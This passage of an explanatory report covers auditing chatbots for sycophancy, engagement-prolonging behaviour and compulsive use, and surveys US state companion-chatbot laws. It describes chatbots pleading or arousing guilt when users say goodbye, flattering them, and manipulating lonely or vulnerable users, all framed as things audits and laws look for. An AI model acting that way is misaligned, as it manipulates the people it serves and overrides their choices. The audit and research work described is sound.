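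| No request for a retry | Replies that are good enough, or users who have given up | Does the signal separate satisfied users from those who left? |
| Return the next day | Usefulness, habit or attachment | Did users plan to return? |

The auditor should also check whether heavy users have more influence on training. In the earlier pricing example, 5% of users sent 44% of the messages, so they would have almost half the influence if training counted each message equally. The company can limit this by capping how many examples it takes from each person.

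A company that charges by the message has an extra reason to reward long chats, but the list is worth making under any revenue model.

### Scoring replies to a goodbye

An auditor with access to the reward models can test directly whether training rewards replies that make it harder for users to leave. The method of Shapira and colleagues works for this if the auditor uses users' goodbyes in place of factual mistakes. For each of 100 goodbyes, the auditor writes two replies of similar length, one a plain farewell and the other using a tactic from the farewell study. The company then scores both replies with every reward model it uses, and the auditor checks which scores higher and by how much.

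Even a small gap in score can make pleading much more common. Suppose pleading replies score 0.2 higher on average, β is 0.1, and the chatbot pleaded at 2% of goodbyes before training. The formula multiplies the odds of pleading by exp(2), or about 7.4, which would raise the rate to about 13%. This prediction is rough, so the auditor should compare it with what the trained chatbot does. If the company combines several reward models, the auditor should use the gap in their combined score.

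The same test works for closing teasers and unneeded questions. The company can also use it to check whether a proposed correction works before spending money on retraining.

### Asking users again weeks later

Most feedback arrives within seconds, before users can know whether the advice was good or their time was well spent. Companies have a practical reason to prefer this fast feedback. Han and colleagues note that slower signals, such as whether people keep using a product, can be much harder to predict from individual replies. But a company can still learn from delayed ratings without training on them.

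The company selects conversations at random and asks the users right after each one how satisfied they are. Four weeks later, it shows them a short summary of the same conversation and asks again. It should also ask whether they stayed longer than they meant to, preferably on the day of the conversation, while they still remember. The figures below are invented.

| Version of the chatbot | Satisfied straight away | Satisfied four weeks later | Stayed longer than they meant to |
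|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable | 82% | 58% | 31% |
| More candid | 76% | 70% | 22% |

A company that looked only at the first column would launch the more agreeable version. The drop from 82% to 58% suggests that the chatbot is good at pleasing people in the moment, and the last column suggests that some of the extra use is unwanted. Satisfaction can fall over time for other reasons, so the difference between versions is more informative than either drop alone. The company should assign the versions at random and report how many people in each group didn't answer the second survey, since those who felt let down may have stopped using the product.

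### Testing before and after each update

The auditor needs a fixed set of test conversations to run on the old version and the new one under the same settings. The set should include the three tests for sycophancy, the 100 goodbyes, and some ordinary tasks to check that a less flattering chatbot hasn't become less helpful. The company must not train on these conversations, or the results will look better than they should.

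Raters should judge the replies without knowing which version wrote them. They can use *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire that measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. In a validation study, people's ratings clearly separated chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy, but the difference was much smaller for excitement than for the other two, so an excited tone alone is weak evidence of sycophancy.

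If 40 of 400 replies from the old version are sycophantic and 64 of 400 from the new one are, the rate has risen from 10% to 16%. The plausible range for the rise is about 1 to 11 percentage points, so the update probably made the chatbot more sycophantic, but how much more is uncertain.

An average like this could still hide the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. If a chatbot manipulates only 2% of users, 100 test accounts drawn at random have a 13% chance of including none of them (0.98¹⁰⁰). The auditor should create matched pairs of accounts that make the same requests. In each pair, one user mentions having plenty of friends and making decisions alone, and the other mentions being lonely and relying on the chatbot for every decision. Gentler replies to the lonely user may be appropriate, but more pleading or more encouragement of a harmful plan is not. The auditor should run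 each pair with memory on and with memory off.

An outside auditor may not know when an update happens. OpenAI, for example, did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Running a small part of the test set every week would catch a large shift, and the auditor could then run the rest.

The company's records should show who can stop a launch when the tests and the users' ratings disagree. The auditor can ask for every case in the past year in which a tester objected to a chatbot's behaviour, along with the decision that followed. The auditor can also ask how quickly the company can restore the previous version.

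## Measuring compulsive use among users

A chatbot can share several features with a slot machine and still have few compulsive users. To find out whether people use it against their own intentions, an auditor needs evidence about the users. Researchers often collect this evidence with questionnaires adapted from the diagnostic criteria for gambling disorder, but some of these can misclassify enthusiastic users as addicted.

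### How clinicians diagnose gambling disorder

A DSM-5 diagnosis of gambling disorder requires at least four of the nine signs below and significant distress or impairment caused by the gambling. A clinician must also rule out a manic episode as a better explanation. The disorder is mild with four or five signs, moderate with six or seven, and severe with eight or nine.

| Sign of gambling disorder | Nearest equivalent for a chatbot |
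|---|---|
| Needs to bet more money for the same excitement | Needs longer or more intense chats for the same effect |
| Is restless or irritable when trying to cut down | Is restless or irritable when trying to chat less |
| Has repeatedly failed to control, cut back or stop gambling | Keeps deleting the app and reinstalling it |
| Is often preoccupied with gambling | Is often preoccupied with the chats |
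| Gambles when distressed | Chats when distressed |
| Returns another day to win back losses | None |
| Lies about the extent of the gambling | Lies about the extent of the chatting |
| Has risked or lost a relationship, job or course of study | The same |
| Relies on others for money after gambling it away | None, unless the person spends heavily in the app |

The two signs about money barely apply to chatbots, so a chatbot user has fewer ways than a gambler to reach the threshold of four. Researchers who lower the threshold need to check the new one against clinical interviews. Chatting when distressed is also a doubtful sign of compulsive use, because many companion chatbots are meant to provide comfort.

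*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, notes that addiction to social chatbots has no official diagnosis. Some studies apply the DSM-5 criteria for behavioural addictions to AI, while others adapt criteria from research on the internet, social media or gaming. Gaming is a closer precedent than gambling because, like chatbot use, it doesn't require a bet. The DSM-5 lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study, but the ICD-11 recognises gaming disorder. Its three core features are impaired control over gaming, giving it increasing priority over other activities, and continuing despite negative consequences.

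Many chatbot studies use six components of addiction proposed by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. Salience means the activity dominates a person's thoughts, and mood modification means the person uses it to change how they feel. Tolerance is a need for more of it, withdrawal is distress without it, conflict is interference with the rest of life, and relapse is a failure to cut down. Conflict and relapse are the closest to compulsive use, while the other four can describe anyone with an absorbing hobby.

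### How an enthusiast can score as addicted

Suppose a questionnaire has one statement for each component, and two invented users rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ines is happily writing a novel with a chatbot's help. Marek keeps arriving late for work after nights using a companion chatbot that he has tried to give up.

| Statement | Component | Ines | Marek |
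|---|---|---|---|
| I often think about what I will ask the chatbot next | Salience | 5 | 2 |
| Using the chatbot improves my mood | Mood modification | 4 | 3 |
| I use it more than I did three months ago | Tolerance | 5 | 2 |
| I would be upset to lose access for a week | Withdrawal | 4 | 3 |
| It has caused me trouble at work or with other people | Conflict | 1 | 5 |
| I have tried to use it less and failed | Relapse | 1 | 5 |
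| **Total** | | **20** | **20** |

Whether a user counts as addicted can depend on how the questionnaire is scored. Two users, Ines and Marek, both count as addicted if the threshold is a total of 18, but only Ines does if the test requires a rating of at least 4 on four of the six statements. An auditor can avoid this discrepancy by reporting conflict and relapse separately, and by never classing someone as a compulsive user based on the other four statements alone.

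The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale includes the statement "I become fully absorbed when using AI chatbots", which could also describe productive work. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that people's own reports of dependence did not match some existing measures, particularly those about time spent.

The choice of cut-off also affects how many people score high. *Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale for Researchers* presents a scale for academics on which the top quarter of scores count as high. By definition, about a quarter of the original sample scored high, however little harm they reported. The developers describe the scale as a screening tool and say that a high score does not indicate clinical addiction, although the scale's name suggests that it does.

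Even a good questionnaire overestimates how common a rare problem is. If 20 of 1,000 users are compulsive, a questionnaire that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else will flag 18 compulsive users and 98 others. The apparent rate is then 11.6% instead of 2%, and only 16% of the people flagged are compulsive users. An auditor should therefore interview some high scorers and some low scorers before reporting a rate.

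### The dispute over the word "addiction"

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, object to the idea of ChatGPT addiction. They found at least four scales to measure it, all based on the criteria for substance use disorders. In their view, calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and impaired functioning, and research on chatbots had not provided it. They compare the concern to earlier moral panics about new technologies, and warn that treating ordinary behaviour as illness could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation.

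Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction and suggest that it could interact with a person's vulnerability to psychosis. Their article is a viewpoint based on emerging clinical observations, so it offers a hypothesis to test. The psychiatrist Octavian Vasiliu (2026) is more cautious. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* reviews possible causes of compulsive use in vulnerable people without proposing a new diagnosis.

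Shen and colleagues reply to the critics that overlooking real problems is also harmful, citing users' accounts of conflict and relapse. These accounts partly answer the objection because they describe harm, but nobody examined the people who wrote them.

An auditor can measure compulsive use without settling the dispute. If many users repeatedly stay up later than they meant to and are exhausted at work, the product has a problem whether or not any of them has a disorder. The critics' four requirements are also a sensible list of what to measure. Their warning applies mainly to how the auditor words the results. The auditor can report, for example, that 9% of users tried to cut down and failed, but not that 9% are addicted, because that is a diagnosis the auditor cannot make.

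### What users describe on Reddit

Shen and colleagues found their 334 Reddit entries by searching for terms such as "addiction" and "hooked", and kept only people's accounts of their own use. They identified three types:

- *Escapist Roleplay* (125 entries). The user becomes immersed in fictional worlds and may prefer them to real life.
- *Pseudosocial Companion* (86 entries). The user is attached to a chatbot as if it were a real friend or partner.
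- *Epistemic Rabbit Hole* (13 entries). The user keeps asking questions, often in the belief that this is productive, while other tasks go undone.

The remaining entries did not indicate a type. Symptoms appeared in 197 entries, of which 55% described salience, 32% conflict, 23% relapse, 19% withdrawal and 14% mood modification. One person kept deleting and reinstalling the app, and felt chest pain when doing anything else. Even among people who described symptoms, most did not mention conflict or relapse, although they might have if asked.

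The typology is useful for designing an audit because each type needs different questions. Someone in an epistemic rabbit hole may have no emotional bond with the chatbot, so a questionnaire about attachment would miss them. But that type is based on only 13 entries, so it is much less certain than the other two.

*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to analyse 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities. The model extracted 8,207 interactions between people and AI companions, and the researchers grouped them by the role the chatbot played. The chatbot was a friend in 36% of interactions and a romantic partner in 31%. The study also used the model to identify signs of addiction based on Griffiths's six components. Disruption of daily life appeared in 25% of interactions with a chatbot acting as a coach, 19% with a guardian and 17% with a friend. This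 is a reason for audits to cover practical advice as well as romance.

The percentages are uncertain. The model's labels for signs of addiction matched human judgement 80% of the time on a sample of 40 items, so labelling errors may explain the difference between guardians and friends. Some roles were also rare, such as soulmates, which accounted for 1.76% of interactions, or about 144. The model also applied the criteria loosely. One user described sending a companion a picture of a burrito and being left blushing and distracted at work. The researchers count this as two signs of addiction, but it could equally describe a new crush.

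Neither study can show how common compulsive use is. Shen and colleagues looked for people with a problem. Agarwal and colleagues studied communities of enthusiasts, and they took only posts with a popularity score above 25 from the largest one, which is about Character.AI. Sixty-three accounts of conflict don't give a rate, because they could come from a product with ten thousand users or one with a hundred million.

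### How many users might be affected

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used software to classify the emotional content of more than 3 million conversations without anyone having to read them. It compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had ranked among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

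The researchers then looked more closely at about 6,000 power users who chatted mainly in English. For most kinds of emotional content, such as affection or seeking support, most of these users showed it in fewer than 1% of their conversations or not at all. The top tenth showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most users' emotional content stayed level or fell, but it rose for a small group. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in the users' lives had caused the rise.

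In a survey with 4,076 replies, power users were only slightly more likely than other users to call ChatGPT a friend. The survey was voluntary and appeared only on the website, although ChatGPT's voice mode was at first available only on phones.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI estimated that roughly 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In a product with 100 million weekly users, the user rate would mean 150,000 people. The estimate measures attachment, not compulsive use. Users may be attached but content and in control, or may be unable to stop asking for trivia without showing any attachment.

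A national survey can reach users of many products at once. For Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the polling firm YouGov surveyed American adults in May 2026. The university classed 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users", a broad category that includes anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for entertainment, personal advice or any of five other purposes. Of this group, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI.

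Of these companion users, 24% said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot, which is about 6% of adult internet users (0.24 × 0.27). Another 27% said their chatbot at times wanted to keep them talking, and 6% said it discouraged them from talking to other people. These answers are useful for deciding what to investigate, but they measure attachment and opinions about the chatbot, not loss of control.

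### Whether heavy use makes people lonelier

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment run jointly by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a type of topic (personal, non-personal or open). Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the study.

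In a month-long randomised trial, participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher for emotional dependence and problematic use. These findings are correlations, because the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topic, but participants decided how much to chat beyond the minimum. People who were already becoming lonelier may have chatted more.

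The companion paper by Phang and colleagues shows how hard it is to establish whether chatbot use reduces social contact or low social contact increases chatbot use. People who had less social contact at the start tended to use the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and people who used it more tended to lose social contact over the month (−0.22). Yet people who began with little contact tended to gain some, perhaps because extreme scores often move towards the average when measured again. Time spent with the chatbot also accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how people's social contact changed (0.22²).

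The trial showed that design can affect use. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for text. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that both voices were associated with less dependence and less problematic use than text. However, that adjustment weakens the comparison, because the voices had changed how long people chatted.

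The experiment provides little evidence about extreme use. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. Scores for problematic use were close to the bottom of the scale. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so they had no true baseline. Participants were slightly less lonely on average by the end, but there was no group without a chatbot for comparison, so the change could be due to the season as easily as to ChatGPT.

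Longer studies have produced evidence that chatbot use predicts loneliness and that loneliness predicts chatbot use. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Increased chatbot use predicted more loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

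Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and resurveyed 439 of them about a year later. People who used it intensively at the first survey tended to do so at the second, and those who kept up heavy use reported lower well-being. Less time with other people in person appeared to account for most of this link. But the researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, alongside well-being, so they can't show which changed first. People with fewer friends nearby might both chat more and feel worse.

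Of the 439 participants, 108 had stopped using the chatbot, so at least some people can stop. Those who did not return for the second survey had used Character.AI more intensively at the start and had reported higher well-being than those who did return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they had measured, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

### When companions help

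*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports experiments in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. People underestimated how much the AI would help. A further study that followed people over time also found a reduction. In the Elon University survey, 77% of companion users said they often or sometimes felt better after using AI, and 16% said they often or sometimes felt worse.

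Short-term relief is compatible with the year-long results, because a chatbot can comfort someone every evening and still take up time they might have spent on a friendship. The same person can also benefit from a chatbot and have a problem with it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research by Liu and colleagues that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely but scored higher for problematic use. An audit that measured only loneliness would count these users as successes and miss their problematic use.

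Some evidence suggests that AI companions are not unusually habit-forming. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games proved more habit-forming. This counts against the idea that companions hook most people who try them, but with so few participants, the trial could easily have missed an effect on one person in a hundred. A habit of playing word games may also be welcome rather than compulsive.

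### Comparing intended and actual time

An audit of users should begin by comparing how long they plan to stay with how long they actually stay. At the start of randomly chosen sessions, the chatbot asks how long the person plans to stay, and the software records when they leave. This gives better evidence of intention than the farewell study, whose participants said goodbye because the software told them to.

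The auditor should report both how often users stay longer than they planned and by how much. Suppose two users each plan ten sessions of 20 minutes. One stays for 40 minutes every time. The other leaves on time in eight sessions but stays for two hours in the other two. Both overrun by 20 minutes on average, but the second may have lost two nights' sleep.

People who stay longer than they planned are sometimes glad they did, so the company should ask them the next day whether they are glad they stayed, don't mind, or wish they had left. Only overruns that people regret or that caused harm are evidence of compulsive use. Asking people how long they plan to stay may itself make them leave sooner, so the company should ask a random half of users and compare session lengths between the halves.

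### Counting failed attempts to cut down

The auditor asks each user whether they decided in the past three months to use the chatbot less, what they tried, and whether the change lasted at least two weeks. If 300 of 2,000 users tried and 180 of them failed, the failure rate is 60% among those who tried but 9% among all users. The report should give both figures, because a low share of all users might only mean that few people wanted to cut down.

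Usage records can support users' answers about compulsive use by showing when someone overrides a time limit they set, or deletes an account and opens another. These events can have innocent causes, such as a new phone, so the auditor should ask the user before counting one as a relapse. The product may also make leaving harder. Shen and colleagues quote a message in which Character.AI warned users deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared".

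### Measuring lost sleep

Records of late-night messages alone are a poor measure of compulsive use. A nurse on night shifts may chat at three in the morning, and someone with insomnia may chat because they are already awake. Instead, volunteers can note each morning for two weeks when they meant to go to sleep, when they did, and what kept them up. The auditor then compares each person's nights with and without late chatting, which removes fixed differences between people, such as their jobs.

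A bad day can cause both a long chat and a bad night's sleep. To test whether the chatbot is affecting sleep, the company could offer volunteers a bedtime limit on chatting and switch it on for randomly chosen weeks. If people sleep longer in those weeks, the late chats were probably shortening their sleep. If they lie awake or move to another app instead, the chats were probably not the cause.

### Studying the heaviest users without ignoring the rest

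A random sample of 1,000 users includes only about ten from the heaviest 1%, too few for reliable estimates about that group. The auditor should rank users by time spent, sample more of the heavy users, and weight the results to match the whole user base. The auditor must also define compulsive use before anyone sees the data. The definition could be repeatedly using the product for longer than intended and regretting it, a failed attempt to cut down, or continued use despite lost sleep or trouble at work. The results below are invented.

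| Users ranked by time | People surveyed | Compulsive users found | Rate | Share of all compulsive users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 300 | 60 | 20% | 13% |
| Next 9% | 300 | 15 | 5% | 29% |
| Other 90% | 400 | 4 | 1% | 58% |

The overall rate is 1.55% (0.01 × 20 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.90 × 1). The heaviest users are by far the most likely to be compulsive, but most compulsive users are in the bottom 90% because that group is so large. A company that checked only its heaviest users would miss them. The rate for the bottom group is also the least certain. Four people out of 400 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 2.5%, so a real audit should survey more people in that group.

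The auditor should also report the share of total chat time that comes from each group and from compulsive users. If compulsive users make up 1.55% of people but 15% of chat time, the company has more to lose from helping them cut down than one would expect from the 1.55% alone.

### Choosing a comparison group

None of these measures shows that the chatbot caused the problem. Users who sleep badly or feel lonely might do so anyway, so the auditor needs to compare them with similar people who don't use the chatbot.

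Studies should at least compare users with non-users who resembled them in age, living situation, loneliness and sleep before the users began. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of this kind by Finnish researchers. They compared the Reddit posts of Replika users with those of similar people over time, and found that the Replika users' posts began to show more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Matching removes only the differences researchers know about. For example, a breakup that someone never mentioned online could lead them both to start using Replika and to feel despair.

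Random assignment deals with such hidden differences. For new users, the auditor can recruit people interested in a companion chatbot and give half of them access now and half in three months. A third group could spend the same amount of time each day on something else, like the word-game players, to show whether any effect is specific to the chatbot. Everyone should complete the questionnaires before the first chat. The auditor should keep surveying people who stop chatting, because they may be the people the chatbot harmed or those who never needed it.

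For existing heavy users, the better experiment is to ask a random half of the volunteers to halve their chatbot use for a month, much as the Australian researchers asked bettors to opt out of marketing. If their sleep and social contact improve more than the other volunteers', heavy use had probably been harming both. Anyone who relies on the chatbot in a crisis should not take part, and the researchers need a way to get help quickly to any volunteer who struggles with the reduction.

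To find out whether a feature is responsible for compulsive use, the company can switch it off for a random group of users or vary its strength, as Kirk and colleagues did with relationship-seeking. If compulsive use rises steadily with the feature's strength, that is much stronger evidence that the feature is responsible than a single comparison between on and off.

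## Checking a product against American law and court rulings

An auditor can show that a chatbot breaks American law without finding any compulsive users, because state chatbot laws require certain notices and safety procedures, and some ban particular features for people under 18. Lawsuits over harm are harder to win, because the person suing usually has to prove that the product caused the harm.

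### Laws in force and laws about to start

By June 2026, eleven states had passed chatbot laws, according to Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, game characters that discuss only the game, and smart speakers that don't sustain a relationship.

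The operator, meaning whoever offers the chatbot in California, has four main duties:

- If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must tell users that it is AI.
- The operator must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services.
- It must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.
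- It must tell users it knows to be minors that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year on their crisis referrals. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

It is unclear how far SB 243 applies to general-purpose chatbots. The trade group TechNet complained that the bill's definition of a companion chatbot still included them, and asked whether a chatbot that conducts a mock job interview is meeting a social need. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers, records this objection but contrasts companion chatbots with ChatGPT and Gemini. The law is more likely to cover a general-purpose chatbot if it has persistent memory and an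 affectionate persona.

New York's first AI companion law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect in November 2025. It covers companions that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must detect and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and regularly remind all users, adults included, that they are not talking to a human. A second law, Article 48, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

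| Law | Start | Reminders | Limits on features for minors | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force | Every three hours for known minors | Sexual content only | Injured users |
| New York, Article 47 | In force | Every three hours for everyone | None | Attorney general |
| New York, Article 48 | January 2027 | None | Twelve banned features | Attorney general |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | January 2027 | Every three hours for minors | Rewards that prolong use; guilt when a user leaves | Injured users |
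| Idaho, S 1297 | July 2027 | A permanent label, or every three hours, for minors | Unpredictable rewards | Attorney general |
| Nebraska, LB 525 | July 2027 | Same as Idaho | Unpredictable rewards | Attorney general |

Connecticut's SB 5 and Washington's HB 2225 require reminders every three hours for adults and every hour for minors, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Connecticut also extends the crisis protocol to users who talk about harming others. Washington restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" for minors. IAPP's *A view from DC* gives the example of asking for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". An auditor can check for this with the gift test for paid intimacy.

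The reminders differ in content as well as timing. California and Oregon require them to suggest a break, while Idaho and Nebraska require only a notice that the chatbot is AI. Many users would never see a three-hour reminder. The California analysis cites an estimate that Character.AI's users average about two hours a day, so the average user would stop before the first reminder even if they spent all that time in one sitting.

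### The ban on unpredictable rewards that California dropped

The earliest versions of SB 243 focused on gambling-style rewards. They required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving minors rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". The second half of that phrase describes a variable-ratio schedule. An Assembly analysis by the California Legislature used a term from psychology for the pattern, calling it a "variable reinforcement schedule".

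The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025) show that lawmakers first extended the rewards clause from minors to all users, then deleted it in the amendments of 4 September 2025. Those amendments also removed a requirement for regular independent audits. The analysis of the amended bill describes several of the changes but not the deletion of the rewards clause. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support that month over four other changes, including the removal of the audit requirement.

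The deleted clause was drafted much too broadly. Besides banning unpredictable rewards, it would have required operators to prevent chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", with no exception for useful features. A chatbot that suggested a helpful next step might have broken that rule. A narrower clause could have kept the ban on unpredictable rewards and left out the broader requirement.

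### Where the ban survived

Three other states enacted a rewards clause in 2026, each applying only to minors. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) forbids operators to give minors "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals" with the intent to encourage more engagement. The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026) has almost the same wording. Idaho's *Statement of Purpose* describes the clause as a ban on "gamification", but the clause is narrower because it does not cover predictable rewards.

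The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) goes further by requiring operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from delivering a system of rewards or affirmations, "either on a variable schedule or otherwise", if the purpose is to reinforce behaviour or maximise the time users spend. No court has applied these clauses yet, so the readings below are only the most likely ones.

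| Feature offered to minors | Idaho and Nebraska | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Coins for a seven-day streak | Allowed, because users can predict the reward | Banned if the purpose is to reinforce use |
| Coins at random moments | Banned if the company intends to raise engagement | Banned if the purpose is to reinforce use |
| Affection that varies unpredictably | Probably allowed, because affection is unlike points | Possibly banned as a system of "affirmations" |
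| Regenerated replies of varying quality | Probably allowed | Probably allowed, unless the company varies quality to prolong use |

All three laws depend on the company's intent or purpose, so launch records matter as much as the feature itself. If a team tested random coins, saw daily visits rise and launched the coins for that reason, its purpose is fairly clear. Purpose is much harder to prove when a chatbot learned the behavior in training.

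These clauses are the most direct use of gambling research in American chatbot law, but no published study has tested whether unpredictability itself prolongs chatbot use.

Oregon also bans a tactic that the farewell study tested. When a minor wants to end a conversation, use the companion less or delete their account, the companion must not express distress or loneliness, or otherwise try to arouse guilt or sympathy. The ban covers "Please don't leave, I need you!" but probably not "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", which appeals to curiosity. An auditor who tests only for legal compliance would therefore miss the most effective tactic in the study.

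### New York's twelve banned features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed Article 48 on 28 October 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies to any generative AI system that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation, except certain business, research and technical tools. Unlike Article 47, it therefore appears to cover general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Several of the twelve features correspond to tests in an audit for compulsion. With minors, a chatbot may not claim to have human emotions, imply a personal relationship with the user, make emotional appeals, flatter, or ask unprompted questions about feelings. It may not encourage secrecy or isolation, or use information about the user's health or personal life from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago. A ban on outputs that "optimize user engagement" applies only where those outputs override the chatbot's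 safety guardrails.

The law has no clause on rewards, so it doesn't expressly ban streaks or coins awarded at random. The attorney general can extend the law to other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, and can seek up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order a company to destroy data it obtained unlawfully and any algorithm trained on that data.

The rules on age also affect adults, because an operator may offer the banned features only after using an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor. Until regulations change this, ticking a box to claim to be an adult isn't enough. Operators must offer more than one method, including one that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator.

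The Business Council opposed an earlier version of the bill in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, arguing that it would effectively ban minors from useful tools and would cover educational products. In Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, asked where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. If a 15-year-old asks a chatbot which of two essay openings is better, the reply "The first is clearer" seems to be allowed, but "I prefer the first" might count as a personal opinion, which the law also bans.

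The memory rule also has a drawback, because it would stop a chatbot from connecting a teenager's worrying remarks across sessions. An operator could have trained staff or a separate safety system look for such patterns, but should get legal advice on whether the ban allows the chatbot to act on what they find.

### One invented app in two states

Suppose a company runs Juniper, a companion app open to anyone aged 13 or over. New users type in a date of birth. Their character remembers what they say, sends "I miss you" after two days of silence, and gives 50 coins for a seven-day streak. The app has no crisis protocol, and it mentions AI only in its terms of service.

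| Feature | California, SB 243 | New York until 31 December 2026 | New York from 1 January 2027, for minors and users of unconfirmed age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | No change | No change | Stop using health and personal details from earlier sessions or from more than twelve hours ago |
| "I miss you" notification | No change | No change | Replace with a neutral message or remove |
| Seven-day streak | No change | No change | No express ban, but the character can't plead with users to keep it |
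| Affectionate character | Disclose that it is AI | Remind all users that it is AI | Remove claims of feelings, flattery and any suggestion of a relationship |
| Age check | Treat users who enter a minor's date of birth as minors | No change | Add approved methods of confirming adulthood |

Juniper must write a crisis protocol for both states and publish it for California. It must also give California's warning about minors. For users whose entered date of birth makes them under 18, it must add break reminders and take measures against sexual content. SB 243 otherwise allows Juniper to keep its three most suspect features unchanged.

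In New York, the company could argue that a notification to an absent user is not part of an "interaction" and so falls outside Article 48. That argument would be risky because the law also refers to unprompted outputs. Once Juniper removes everything on the list, little of the companion remains, so the company may find it simpler to offer minors a plain assistant or exclude them. Article 47 will still apply to adults.

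California went beyond SB 243 in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children, show how they tried to remove them and submit to an independent audit, Levy reports. Lawmakers had cut audits from SB 243 a year earlier, and the new law brings them back in another form. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the new measures also limit chatbot sessions. Juniper needs to check these rules too before it decides to keep its streak.

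Suppose a fault causes Juniper to skip four reminders for each of 500 minors in California. If a court counted each missed reminder as a violation and every user could prove an injury, the minimum damages would be $2 million (500 × 4 × $1,000). TechNet objected to this kind of liability for a glitch. Nebraska, by contrast, caps civil penalties at $500,000 per operator.

### The argument against a patchwork

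The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, makes the broadest case against the state approach. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills and warns that they could create a patchwork that is hard to follow and fails to protect children. Ambrose thinks many of the bills copy ineffective social media rules, such as age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose also rejects time limits and the "addiction" narrative, and prefers parental controls, research and a setting that lets parents mark a device as a child's.

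Most bills never become law, so companies have to obey fewer rules than the count of 100 suggests. MultiState sees growing agreement among the states that have acted, and the nearly identical clauses in Idaho and Nebraska support this. A company can handle some differences between states by following the strictest rule everywhere, such as hourly reminders for all minors. This works less well for New York's memory ban, because applying it everywhere would make the product worse for teenagers in every other state.

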